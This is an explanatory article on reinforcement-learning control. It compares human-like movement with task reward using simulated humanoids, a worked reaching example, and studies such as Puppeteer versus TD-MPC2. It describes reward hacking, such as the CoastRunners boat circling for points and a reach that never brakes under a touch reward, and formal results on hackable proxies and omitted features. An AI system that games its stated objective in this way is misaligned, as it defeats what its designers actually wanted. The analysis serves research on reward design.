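# Human-likeness and task success in reinforcement-learning control

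## What a reward says and what human-like means

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to control simulated bodies, robots, vehicles and video game characters. They write the reward formula themselves, and it usually covers what they want the agent to achieve and very little of how it should move. Agents trained this way often reach the goal by movements that no person would make. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much this behaviour differs from what people do, and how much reward an agent gives up when it has to behave more like them.

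### A body that earns reward for forward speed

A standard test case is *Humanoid*, a practice environment in the widely used software library Gymnasium. It simulates a body with a torso, two arms and two legs, and the aim is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over.

Every 0.015 seconds the agent receives the state, which here is 348 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the body parts and the forces on them. It responds with an action, seventeen numbers between −0.4 and 0.4 that each set the torque (twisting force) at one joint. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives every possible action a probability in every state. Training changes the policy but not the body or the physics.

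After each action the environment pays out a reward:

reward = 5 (while the torso is between 1 and 2 metres high) + 1.25 × forward speed − control cost − contact cost

The control cost is 0.1 times the sum of the squared action numbers, so it is at most about 0.27 per step. The contact cost is a very small multiple of the squared forces from outside the body. An episode, meaning one attempt, lasts 1,000 steps (15 seconds) but ends early if the torso leaves the permitted height range.

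The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in an episode. Most training methods give later rewards less weight by maximising r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a little over a third of its full weight. The sums below ignore discounting and the two small costs. A body that walks at 1 metre per second for the whole episode has a return of 1,000 × (5 + 1.25) = 6,250.

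Apart from the small penalty for effort, nothing in the formula concerns the arms, stride length or sideways drift. The formula also doesn't require the gait to be a walk.

### Return, task success and human-likeness

The return is one fact about a policy. Whether the body did what its designer intended is another, and it needs its own test or a person's judgement; that is task success. How human the behaviour looks is a separate matter again. Suppose the designer wants the body to cross a line ten metres ahead without leaving a lane two metres wide. Four invented policies show how the answers come apart:

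| Policy | Return | Crosses the line in its lane | Looks human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk, 1 m/s | 6,250 | yes | yes |
| Same speed, one arm locked overhead, trunk twisted | 6,250 | yes | no |
| Ordinary walk, 1.4 m/s | 6,750 | yes | yes |
| Ordinary walk, 1 m/s forward, drifting out of the lane | 6,250 | no | yes |

Each of the last three policies differs from the ordinary walk in only one column. The drifting walker loses no reward because the formula counts only forward speed. Gymnasium's default state also omits the torso's position on the floor, so the agent gets no information about where the lane is.

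A body that fails the task can also get a higher return than one that succeeds. A body that stands still for 15 seconds gets a return of 5,000, four fifths of what the ordinary walk earns, and never gets near the line. A body that sprints down the lane at 3 metres per second crosses the line after about 220 steps, but if it then falls at step 500, its return is only 4,375.

### Under-specified rewards and reward hacking

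A reward is under-specified when policies that differ in ways people care about score the same or nearly the same. The ordinary walk and the twisted one are an example. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for humanoid rewards in much this sense. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies it to rewards that a robot learns from human teaching. In its example, a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the robot passes to a person. The demonstrations then provide poor information about that distance, even if they cover the rest of the task well.

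Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The best-known case is a boat race described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explained that the reward for hitting targets had changed which policy was best.

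The boat example shows how under-specification and reward hacking are related. The reward included no points for progress, so an agent could ignore the race. That alone is under-specification, and an agent might still have finished the course. Circling became a hack because the reappearing targets made it score higher than racing.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this difference formally. It compares the proxy, which is the reward the agent receives, with a true reward that captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans both and skips the kitchen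 ties with one that cleans everything, but a dirtier house never outscores a cleaner one. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true rewards are 1 and 2.

The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that choose actions by probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a standard almost no proxy can meet does not help to tell good proxies from bad ones. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy. In their traffic example, the base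 policy is a model of human driving. Higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but this correlation disappears once an agent maximises average speed.

Laidlaw and colleagues' account fits the humanoid well. Someone who writes a reward for forward speed is probably picturing a person walking or running, and among such gaits speed is a fair stand-in for walking well. The account also makes hacking harder to establish than everyday usage does, because an ugly gait is a hack only if the true reward includes how the gait looks or if something else the designer valued got worse.

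The behaviour an agent learns also depends on more than the reward. *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards (2024)* describes a simulated humanoid that learned to jump along with both feet when every episode began with both feet on the ground. It learned to walk when episodes began with one leg, chosen at random, already lifted. The two gaits may not have earned equal returns; the paper's tentative explanation is that early in training the body was more likely to come across two-footed jumps than single steps. An odd gait may therefore reflect which movements the agent happened to try during training. Conversely, a decent-looking gait may appear only because the training method is too weak to find anything that earns more reward. Skalse and colleagues mention the Half-Cheetah, a much-studied simulated runner, for which a stronger optimiser found a cartwheel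 that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Adding terms to the formula helps correct odd movements one at a time. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward code. One of its formulas for a running humanoid already had terms for alternating the legs, keeping the torso upright and not leaving the ground with both feet. A person watched the result and reported that it looked like a "duck walk". The model then proposed a larger reward for an upright torso and a new one for height.

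When researchers compare a human-like policy with whatever scores best, three outcomes are possible:

- The human-like policy ties, as the ordinary walk does with the twisted one. The designer can have the human-like version for nothing, but only by adding something that selects it.
- The top score goes to behaviour that the designer did not want, as in the boat race. A better optimiser makes matters worse.
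- The human-like policy scores lower than one that does the task perfectly well in a strange way. If a stiff-armed scuttle keeps up 3 metres per second and an ordinary run manages 2.5, the returns are 8,750 and 8,125. The difference of 625 is a simple instance of the reward gap, the return given up when policies must reach a given level of human-likeness.

The last two can describe the same pair of policies. A designer who wanted only speed would call the scuttle a success, while one who wanted human-like running would call it a hack, even though the returns are the same.

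### Motion capture and the meaning of human-like

Human-likeness is how closely behaviour resembles what people do, by some stated measure. Body movement is usually compared with motion capture data. Cameras or sensors track a performer many times a second, and software turns the readings into the changing pose of a skeleton. Tirinzoni and colleagues, for example, trained on 8,902 recordings from AMASS, a large collection of such data. The recordings totalled about 29 hours and ranged from a few seconds of running to more than three minutes of dancing or housework.

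The limits of these recordings affect any measure built on them. They give the positions and orientations of body parts but not forces, so an agent still has to work out which torques would produce the movement. In some recordings, joints flicker or limbs pass through the body, which a simulated body cannot reproduce exactly. Tirinzoni and colleagues also removed movements that involve objects, such as stepping on boxes. A performer rarely has the same proportions as the robot or simulated figure, so engineers retarget the data by recomputing each movement for the other skeleton. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) used 836 retargeted clips. Measuring closeness to motion capture therefore means comparing an agent with cleaned and converted recordings of particular people making particular movements.

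A motion prior is anything learned from human movement data that steers a policy towards similar movement. A task-only agent has no motion prior. It trains on the task reward, with no human data and no terms for style.

Several words often stand in for "human-like", but they mean different things. "Natural" is the loosest. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* informally defines natural motions as human-like ones, but a reader may take the word to mean relaxed or physically believable movement. "Natural" can also describe the way an animal moves, such as a cat trotting.

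Smoothness has a precise definition that doesn't refer to human movement. The reward for a walking robot in *RuN* (2025) includes two penalties calculated from the robot's own commands, one on the squared change between successive actions and another on how abruptly that change varies. A factory arm moving at constant speed would do well on both but look mechanical, and human movement can be jerky, as when someone grabs at a slipping cup.

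Behaviour can be easy to predict from the reward, or easy to predict after watching it for a while. Clark and Amodei complained that behaviour like the boat's breaks the engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable, and they had not foreseen it from the reward. But anyone who watches the boat for a minute can predict where it will go next. Human behaviour, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, can be much harder to predict.

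Designers want human-like behaviour because audiences expect it of animated characters, people may find a machine working beside them easier to understand if it moves in familiar ways, and human examples can supply much of what a reward formula leaves out. They may not want it where the machine's body differs from a person's or where close imitation makes the machine less capable. For example, *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023) reports that a humanoid robot trained with a heavy weight on copying a reference gait walked well on flat ground but failed to adapt to pushes and uneven terrain.

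## A reaching movement worked out by hand

Because the walking humanoid is too complicated for anyone to calculate its best policy on paper, this section uses a hand reaching for a target, which is simple enough to calculate exactly how much moving like a person reduces task success.

The hand has to travel 0.4 metres along a straight line. It starts at rest and should end at rest, and its acceleration can't exceed 4 m/s² in either direction. The policy chooses the acceleration at each moment.

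Real reaching leaves even more unspecified. A reaching task doesn't determine the hand's path, its timing along that path, or the angles of the joints, as Engelbrecht (2001) points out in *Minimum Principles in Motor Control*, a review of theories of human movement. Yet people reach in much the same way. The hand usually follows a nearly straight line, and its speed follows a bell-shaped curve (Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara, 2026, *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*).

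### An abrupt reach and a smooth one

The quickest way to reach the target and stop is to accelerate fully for half the time and brake fully for the other half. For a distance D, acceleration limit a and duration T, the hand's speed after t seconds can't exceed a·t. Because the hand has to stop at time T, its speed can't exceed a(T − t) either. The distance is the area under the speed curve, so D can't exceed the area of the triangle these two limits enclose, which is aT²/4. T is therefore at least 2√(D/a), which is 0.632 seconds here. The hand reaches 1.26 m/s halfway.

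The standard model of a human-like reach is the minimum-jerk model from *The coordination of arm movements* (Flash and Hogan, 1985). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The model predicts that, of all possible movements, people make the one with the smallest total squared jerk from start to finish.

Engelbrecht sets out the derivation. The calculus of variations shows that the sixth derivative of position must be zero, so position is a fifth-degree polynomial in time. Such a polynomial has six coefficients. Six conditions determine them: the position, speed and acceleration at each end, with speed and acceleration both zero. With τ = t/T for the fraction of the duration that has passed, the result is

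position = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

Differentiating twice gives an acceleration of (D/T²) × 60τ(1 − τ)(1 − 2τ). It peaks about a fifth of the way through, at 5.77 D/T². To keep that peak within 4 m/s², the smooth reach needs 0.760 seconds, about 20 percent longer than the abrupt one.

The 0.760 seconds comes from the acceleration limit, not from the minimum-jerk model. Total squared jerk is 720D²/T⁵, which keeps falling as the duration T increases, so minimising jerk alone gives no finite duration. Engelbrecht notes that the usual fix is to add a penalty for time. A person in no hurry might well take longer than 0.760 seconds.

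Minimum jerk also only approximates human reaching. Engelbrecht's review lists experiments in which hand paths curved noticeably near the edge of the arm's range, and others in which speed tended to peak early in slow movements and late in fast ones. Hogan himself had argued that such a principle should not be presented as the cause of the behaviour it describes.

The abrupt reach resembles the human pattern in its straight path and its single, symmetric peak in speed. Its ratio of peak speed to average speed is 2, compared with 1.875 for the smooth reach. The two reaches differ clearly in jerk. The abrupt reach switches its acceleration instantly at the start, middle and end, so its squared jerk is infinite. A measure of human-likeness based only on the path and peak speed would hardly distinguish the two.

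### Three rewards for the same reach

Consider three rewards that a designer might write for this task:

- The deadline reward pays one point if the hand is resting at the target within one second.
- The timed reward pays the same point but charges one point per second until the hand rests there or the second runs out.
- The touch reward works like the timed reward, except that merely touching the target counts as finishing.

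| Movement | Time to target | Speed at target | Deadline reward | Timed reward | Touch reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt reach | 0.632 s | 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Smooth reach | 0.760 s | 0 | 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Full acceleration, no braking | 0.447 s | 1.79 m/s | 0 | −1 | 0.553 |

The deadline reward scores the two reaches equally. It is under-specified, so an agent trained on it could learn either reach or many others. The timed reward scores the human-like reach 0.127 points lower than the other, although both do the task.

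Under the touch reward, the best policy never brakes. The hand passes through the target after √(2D/a) = 0.447 seconds, and even if it braked from there, it would stop 0.4 metres past the target. If the designer wanted the hand to rest at the target, this is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with ordinary reaching as the base policy. In reaches that stop at the target, the hand touches the target and comes to rest at the same instant, so the touch reward and the timed reward agree perfectly. The two rewards differ only when an agent optimises the touch reward.

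Moving smoothly would not prevent the hack. A minimum-jerk movement aimed at a point 0.8 metres away passes the target halfway through, after 0.537 seconds, at 1.40 m/s. It receives more touch reward than either reach that stops, even though its speed curve has exactly the human shape.

### Charging for effort

Designers often add a charge for effort to discourage violent movement, as several studies of simulated walkers have done. A common form is a weight w times the total of squared acceleration over the movement. That total is 4² × 0.632 = 10.12 for the abrupt reach. For the smooth reach it is (120/7) × D²/T³, or 6.25. (The units don't matter here.) With this charge added to the timed reward, the returns are

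abrupt: 0.368 − 10.12w

smooth: 0.240 − 6.25w

The smooth reach saves 3.87 units of effort and costs 0.127 seconds, so it comes out ahead once w exceeds 0.127/3.87, or about 0.033.

A third movement has a higher return than the smooth reach at every value of w, including those where the smooth reach beats the abrupt one. It accelerates fully for 0.107 seconds, shifts steadily from full acceleration to full braking over the next 0.477 seconds, and then brakes fully for another 0.107 seconds. Its return is higher because it takes less time than the smooth reach (0.690 seconds) and uses less effort (5.95 units). At w = 0.033, its return is about 0.114, while the abrupt and smooth reaches each have a return of about 0.034.

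The reason is that squared acceleration and squared jerk are different quantities. For a fixed duration, the least-effort reach has an acceleration that falls linearly from a hard push at the start to hard braking at the end. If the acceleration limit allows it, this reach uses 12D²/T³ units of effort, while minimum jerk uses about 17.1D²/T³. The least-effort reach also starts with a jolt, because its acceleration jumps immediately to its highest value. A designer who wants the minimum-jerk curve has to penalize jerk and require zero acceleration at both ends. An effort penalty makes the optimal movement gentler, but does not by itself make it look human.

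### When all-or-nothing control is best

The abrupt reach uses only the extreme actions, which control engineers call bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) investigates why trained agents so often behave this way.

Their analysis makes several assumptions. Time is continuous and nothing is random. The action has fixed limits and enters the equations of motion linearly, so that doubling the action doubles its effect. The reward depends on the state, minus a possible charge for the action. A standard result called Pontryagin's maximum principle then gives a condition that the best action must satisfy at every moment. It has to maximise

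(value of pushing) × action − charge for the action

The value of pushing measures how much a slightly stronger push now would improve everything that follows. It changes during the movement.

Without a penalty, the expression is a straight line in the action, which is highest at one end of the allowed interval, so the best action is full power one way or the other. With a penalty proportional to the square of the action, the expression becomes an upside-down parabola, whose peak can lie anywhere between the limits. In the third reach, the action stays at the limit when the value of pushing is large and moves steadily between the limits when the value is small.

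The argument does not determine the action when the value of pushing is zero, because every action is then equally good. This happens under the deadline reward, where the smooth reach finishes with 0.24 seconds to spare, so a slightly weaker push loses no reward. All-or-nothing control therefore results from pressure on time or speed, not from reinforcement learning as such.

Real training differs from these assumptions because agents act in discrete steps and often at random. Seyde and colleagues therefore tested the idea with four learning methods on simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving two-legged and four-legged bodies. They compared ordinary agents, which could choose any strength of action, with agents restricted to the two extremes for each joint. The restricted agents generally did about as well. The ordinary agents also drifted towards the extremes on several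 tasks, particularly with the walking bodies.

The exceptions fit the theory. In one task that penalized effort, the restricted agent swung the pole up and balanced it, but it kept incurring the penalty because it couldn't choose a small push. On the four-legged runner, however, Seyde and colleagues found that penalizing large or abrupt actions could lower the score on the original reward.

### Near-optimal policies and the reward gap

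The comparison between the abrupt and smooth reaches can be stated for any task. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average return over many episodes, and J* for the best expected return of any policy. For a tolerance ε, the near-optimal policies are those with

J(π) ≥ J* − ε

Now let H(π) be the human-likeness of the policy by some stated measure, and let h be the level that a designer requires. The reward gap is

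G(h) = J* − (the best J(π) among policies with H(π) ≥ h)

The definition assumes that at least one policy reaches level h and that each best return is actually attained.

The gap is J* minus the best return among policies with H(π) ≥ h. These policies are a subset of all policies, so their best return can't exceed J*, and the gap can't be negative.

By the same reasoning, the gap never shrinks as h rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer policies to choose from. The definition also implies that the near-optimal set contains a policy of human-likeness h exactly when G(h) is at most ε.

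Suppose only minimum-jerk curves count as human-like. The gap is then zero under the deadline reward and 0.127 under the timed reward. Under the timed reward, the near-optimal set therefore contains a human-like reach if ε is 0.13 but not if it is 0.1. Adding the effort charge at w = 0.033 reduces the gap to about 0.08, measured against the third movement. Measured against the abrupt reach instead, the human-like reach would seem to lose no reward, so a comparison with one rival policy can make the gap look smaller than it is.

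Under the touch reward, the gap is 0.313 if the measure accepts only smooth reaches that stop at the target, and at most 0.09 if it also accepts the smooth swing that passes through the target.

The percentage lost also depends on how many points the designer gives for reaching the target. The 0.127 points lost under the timed reward are 35 percent of the best return. If the designer gave ten points for reaching the target instead of one, the same loss would be 1.4 percent, even though neither reach would change.

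### Why a restriction can still raise the score

The proof concerns the best policies that exist. Training usually finds something worse, and how much worse may depend on which policies it has to search. If ordinary training falls short of the best return by e₀, and training restricted to human-like policies falls short of the best human-like return by e₁, then

restricted score − ordinary score = e₀ − e₁ − G(h)

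The restricted agent scores higher whenever e₀ is greater than e₁ + G(h).

For example, suppose an agent trained on the timed reward settles on a clumsy reach that takes 0.9 seconds and earns 0.1. A second, human-like agent chooses only among minimum-jerk curves, so it only has to learn the distance and duration of the reach. If it finds the best curve, it earns 0.240, which is 0.14 more than the first agent, even though the gap is still 0.127.

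In experiments by Seyde and colleagues, a restriction unrelated to human movement helped agents learn. They made some tasks harder to learn by giving rewards only rarely. On the cart-and-pole and two-legged walking tasks, agents limited to the extreme actions reached about the same final score as ordinary agents but got there sooner, because large actions took them to more places. When the experimenters also penalized effort on the tasks with rare rewards, the ordinary agents learned to save effort and never found the reward. The restricted agents couldn't save effort, so they kept moving and solved the tasks. Human demonstrations have similarly helped a simulated robot hand learn.

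If a trained human-like agent outscores a task-only agent, the task-only agent has therefore not found the best policy, and the result is not evidence of a negative gap. Similarly, a human-like agent may score lower because it trained badly, so the difference between two trained scores can overstate or understate the gap.

### Features that the reward omits

The abrupt reach scores best under the timed reward because it uses as much acceleration as the limit allows at every moment. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and prefers more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

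Their first theorem assumes that the reward is continuous and strictly increases with every feature it includes. If optimisation then settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could increase the reward by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

In the reaching example, the reward depends on speed of arrival but not on gentleness. Because arriving faster requires rougher movement, the best policy is as rough as the limit permits.

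The theorem depends on both assumptions. The deadline reward doesn't increase with earlier arrival, so the smooth reach gets the same reward as a faster one and the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to an omitted feature that doesn't compete with the reward, such as the position of the humanoid's arm if it makes no difference to speed. The theorem therefore predicts ugly movement only where moving gracefully would lower the reward.

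Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit, so that the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. In the hand's case the damage is limited, because the limit on acceleration also caps how rough the movement can be. They also note that a feature at its minimum may not make the outcome bad.

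They also show that the harm disappears if the agent can improve the features mentioned in the reward while keeping all the omitted ones constant. This is hard in practice because nobody can list everything the reward leaves out. Requiring human-like movement is a partial substitute, since it keeps many unlisted features near their usual values. But it protects only the features that the measure of human-likeness covers, and the smooth swing through the target would still pass a measure of the speed curve.

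### Hackable rewards among high-scoring policies

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy reward cannot be trusted even among policies that already score well, at least by their strict definition. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Over the set of all policies, they find that two rewards that rank the policies differently are hackable unless one is constant. The same result holds among the policies within any tolerance ε of the best return.

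The theorem doesn't cover this example, because the hand has infinitely many positions, but the example shows why the result is plausible. Suppose the designer's true reward is 2 for a smooth reach, 1 for an abrupt one and 0 for a failure. The proxy is the deadline reward, which is 1 for either reach and 0 for a failure. The two rewards never rank any two of these three policies in opposite orders, but the proxy ranks the smooth and abrupt reaches equally.

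Another policy reaches smoothly 95 percent of the time and fails otherwise. Its proxy score is 0.95 and its true score is 1.9, while the abrupt reach scores 1 on both. The abrupt reach therefore scores higher on the proxy, but the designer prefers the policy that sometimes fails. Making ε smaller doesn't prevent this reversal, because a policy that fails more rarely can always produce it.

The result changes if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as at least two policies on the list differ in how often they visit states or take actions there, every true reward has a proxy that gives at least two policies different scores, never reverses the true reward's order, and doesn't reproduce that order exactly. The deadline reward is such a proxy for the list of three reaches.

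They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. An agent that starts with the unreliable smooth reach could increase its proxy score by switching to the abrupt one, which lowers the true score to 1. It could also increase its proxy score by making the smooth reach reliable, which raises the true score to 2. Both changes end with the same proxy score, so which one happens depends on how the agent searches.

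## Simulated humanoids rewarded for moving forward

With a whole simulated body, unlike the reaching hand, researchers have to train agents, see how much reward they earn and look at how they move. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, did this with a simulated humanoid that had 21 powered joints. They wanted to know whether skills such as jumping and turning would emerge from a simple reward if the terrain varied enough. A program generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, hills or walls to steer around. The reward at each step was

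reward = min(forward speed, 4) − 0.005 × (forward speed² + sideways speed²) − 0.05 × (distance from the centre of the track)² − 0.02 × (sum of squared torque commands) + 0.02

A body that runs down the middle of the track at 4 metres per second receives a reward of 3.94 per step before the torque penalty, and running faster earns slightly less. Unlike Gymnasium's formula, this one penalises drifting to the side, but it still has no term for the arms, the trunk or the stride.

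The agents learned to clear hurdles and gaps and to steer around walls, but some did so with "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Heess and colleagues blamed the large number of joints. An agent with so many ways to move can exploit whatever the task leaves unspecified, or settle into a poor gait that no small change improves.

The researchers also repeated the training with identical settings and different random starting points, and the humanoid's gait varied widely from run to run. Some of the differences in gait went along with differences in the final score, but others did not, as expected from an under-specified reward. On every terrain, several agents scored well and also looked good to the researchers, who didn't ask any raters.

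Heess and colleagues hoped that varied terrain would make odd gaits rarer by leaving fewer near-optimal policies, since a gait that happens to work on flat ground may fail on hurdles. They found some support in two simpler bodies, a two-legged walker confined to a plane and a four-legged one. Training on hurdles helped these bodies cope with some unfamiliar conditions, such as changed friction or slopes. But that experiment measured robustness, not appearance, and the humanoid's gait remained unpredictable even on the varied courses.

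### TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (Hansen et al., ICLR 2025) compares a task-only agent with one that has a motion prior. Both control a simulated body with 56 joints, including some in the head, hands and feet.

In five of the eight tasks, the agent sees the scene through a camera: running along a corridor, jumping over hurdles, jumping over gaps, going around walls and climbing stairs. The reward in these five is proportional to forward speed. The other three tasks are standing, walking and running without a camera. The paper describes their reward as displacement in any direction, which is odd for a standing task. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and ends early if any joint other than a foot touches the floor.

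The reward in the camera tasks is proportional to forward speed, so the return is proportional to the distance the body covers before the episode ends, regardless of how it moves.

The task-only agent is TD-MPC2, an existing method that plans with a learned model of the world. The model compresses the current state into a shorter list of numbers. It predicts how an action will change those numbers, what reward will follow and how much reward the agent can expect afterwards. To choose an action, TD-MPC2 generates 512 sequences of three actions, some of them from a policy learned alongside the model. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards, keeps the best 64 and generates new ones similar to those. After eight rounds it acts, then plans again from the new state. Hansen and colleagues also trained the model to predict when an episode would end, so that the planner could take falls into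 account.

Hansen and colleagues' own agent, Puppeteer, consists of two TD-MPC2 agents. The lower one, the tracker, learns to copy human movement. It receives target positions for the head, hands and feet and controls all 56 joints to reach them. Hansen and colleagues trained it on 836 motion-capture clips, using both earlier agents' attempts to copy those clips and the tracker's own practice. They then froze the tracker and trained the upper agent on each task with the ordinary task reward. At each step, the upper agent outputs 15 numbers, a three-dimensional position for each of the five body parts, which the tracker tries to reach.

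Puppeteer's task reward therefore contains nothing about style. The motion prior limits what the upper agent can make the body do, because even a command to put the hands somewhere strange goes through a tracker trained only on human movements.

Hansen and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 earned similar returns on seven of the eight tasks, and TD-MPC2 earned more on the stairs. Two other learning methods, SAC and DreamerV3, made no meaningful progress in the three million steps available, but Hansen and colleagues tested them only on tasks without a camera.

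The seven ties show that the human data didn't noticeably reduce the score. The reward gap could still be positive despite the equal scores, because Puppeteer had a head start. Its tracker had already trained for ten million steps and could keep its balance, while TD-MPC2 started every task from scratch.

### The comparison by 46 raters

To compare how the two agents moved, Hansen and colleagues recruited 46 undergraduate and graduate students from several universities and disciplines. Each student watched ten pairs of ten-second clips, two pairs for each camera task. Each pair had one clip from each agent, in random order. Students chose which clip looked more "natural" and "human-like", which the instructions explained as looking more like the behaviour of a real human. They could also answer that the two were equally natural.

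| Task | Puppeteer more natural | Equally natural | TD-MPC2 more natural | Puppeteer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 | 97.8% |
| Hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Walls | 89 | 2 | 1 | 96.7% |
| Gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 | 93.5% |
| All | 449 | 9 | 2 | 97.6% |

The counts shown here, from the paper's appendix, put "equally natural" at 2.0 percent of answers and TD-MPC2 at 0.4 percent. The main text gives 4 percent and zero instead, but the difference hardly affects the result.

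The main text also describes the preference for Puppeteer as especially pronounced on the stairs, but the table shows its lowest share there. Both could be true in a sense, because a paired comparison records which clip a rater prefers and not how strongly. A student who found the rolling absurd could not record a stronger preference than usual. Perhaps Puppeteer's climbing also looked awkward enough that a few students called it a draw.

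It probably matters little that the raters were students, because the result was not close. Older people or physiotherapists might judge a close contest differently. The small number of clips is a bigger weakness. All 46 students judged the same ten pairs, so the 460 answers concern only twenty clips, and Hansen and colleagues don't explain how they picked them. More raters would not help with that (a later section deals with sampling error). Since every clip came from one of the two agents, the study shows only that Puppeteer looks more human than TD-MPC2, not how close it comes to a real person.

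Hansen and colleagues also report two measurements from the hurdles task as stand-ins for naturalness:

| Measurement on hurdles | TD-MPC2 | Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode length during training (steps) | 70.7 | 100.6 |
| Average torso height at the end of training (cm) | 85.9 | 96 |

Episode length at least partly measures competence, because episodes end when the body falls. An agent that balances better has longer episodes, whether or not its movement looks human. The figure is also an average over all of training, including the early period when TD-MPC2 was still learning to stand and Puppeteer's tracker already could.

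The two agents' similar returns suggest that they covered about the same distance per episode. If so, TD-MPC2 moved faster, since its episodes were shorter. That would fit a body that throws itself forward and falls sooner. But this is only a guess, because the returns and episode lengths may not describe the same stage of training.

Torso height is closer to what the raters saw, because a body that runs in a crouch has a lower torso. It is still a crude measure, because Hansen and colleagues treat higher as better without giving the torso height of a human runner of the same size. A body hopping on tiptoe would score very well, while one that bent its legs before jumping a hurdle, as people do, would lose height. Comparing torso height moment by moment with the motion-capture clips would have been more informative.

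### Rules for ending an episode

TD-MPC2 looked less human than Puppeteer even with a rule against touching the floor. Hansen and colleagues say that without this rule it "degenerates to highly unrealistic behavior", though they give no measurements. The rule therefore gave their task-only agent some guidance about posture from outside the reward formula.

Ending an episode early affects the return in the same way as giving zero reward for every remaining step. A body that is moving forward quickly loses a lot of future reward, which is a heavy penalty even though the reward function doesn't list it as one.

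The same rule can also have the opposite effect. Under the reward that Heess and colleagues used, a body standing still in the middle of the track receives 0.02 per step, minus 0.02 times the sum of its squared torque commands. If that sum is greater than 1 at every step, the reward is always negative, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to move forward would do better by falling over at once.

The discount factor also changes how much a fall reduces the return. TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer both used 0.97, which puts about 60 percent of the total weight on the first 30 steps. A body that moves forward steadily for all 500 steps earns about the same discounted return as one that moves two thirds faster for 30 steps and then falls, although the steady body travels ten times as far. Training with this discount factor therefore does little to discourage falls more than a couple of seconds away, at least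 if each step lasts a few hundredths of a second.

The exact rule for ending an episode affects which postures an agent can use. Heess and colleagues tried two versions. One ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. The ground-based rule prevents crawling and deep crouching. The feet-based rule, if it refers to the straight-line distance, would allow a body to lie stretched out on the floor. Heess and colleagues report that the humanoid's learning was sensitive to the choice of rule, among other things, but they don't report which gaits each version produced.

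Some rules for ending an episode are much stricter. In a humanoid task described in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), the episode ends if the hips tilt more than 15 degrees from upright. No agent could roll for long under that rule, but it would also stop a person who leaned well forward to push a heavy door. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) points out that human movements such as sitting in a chair, getting up from the ground and rolling on the floor make it hard to design a rule for when to stop. A rule that allows only the feet to touch the floor would exclude rolling and getting up from the ground, but would allow a twisted, crouching run.

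### Rolling up the stairs

Hansen and colleagues report that TD-MPC2 reached a higher forward speed and return than Puppeteer on the stairs by learning to "roll" up them, while Puppeteer walked. A roll would normally bring the back, hands or knees into contact with the ground, which should have ended the episode under their rule. They put "roll" in quotation marks and don't explain how the movement fits with that rule.

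The body may have tumbled or spun so that only its feet touched anything. The simulator may have treated the steps as separate objects from the floor, so that landing on them with the back didn't count. Or the contact may have ended the episode, but only after the body had travelled further than Puppeteer did. A record of which joints touched which surfaces would show which explanation is right.

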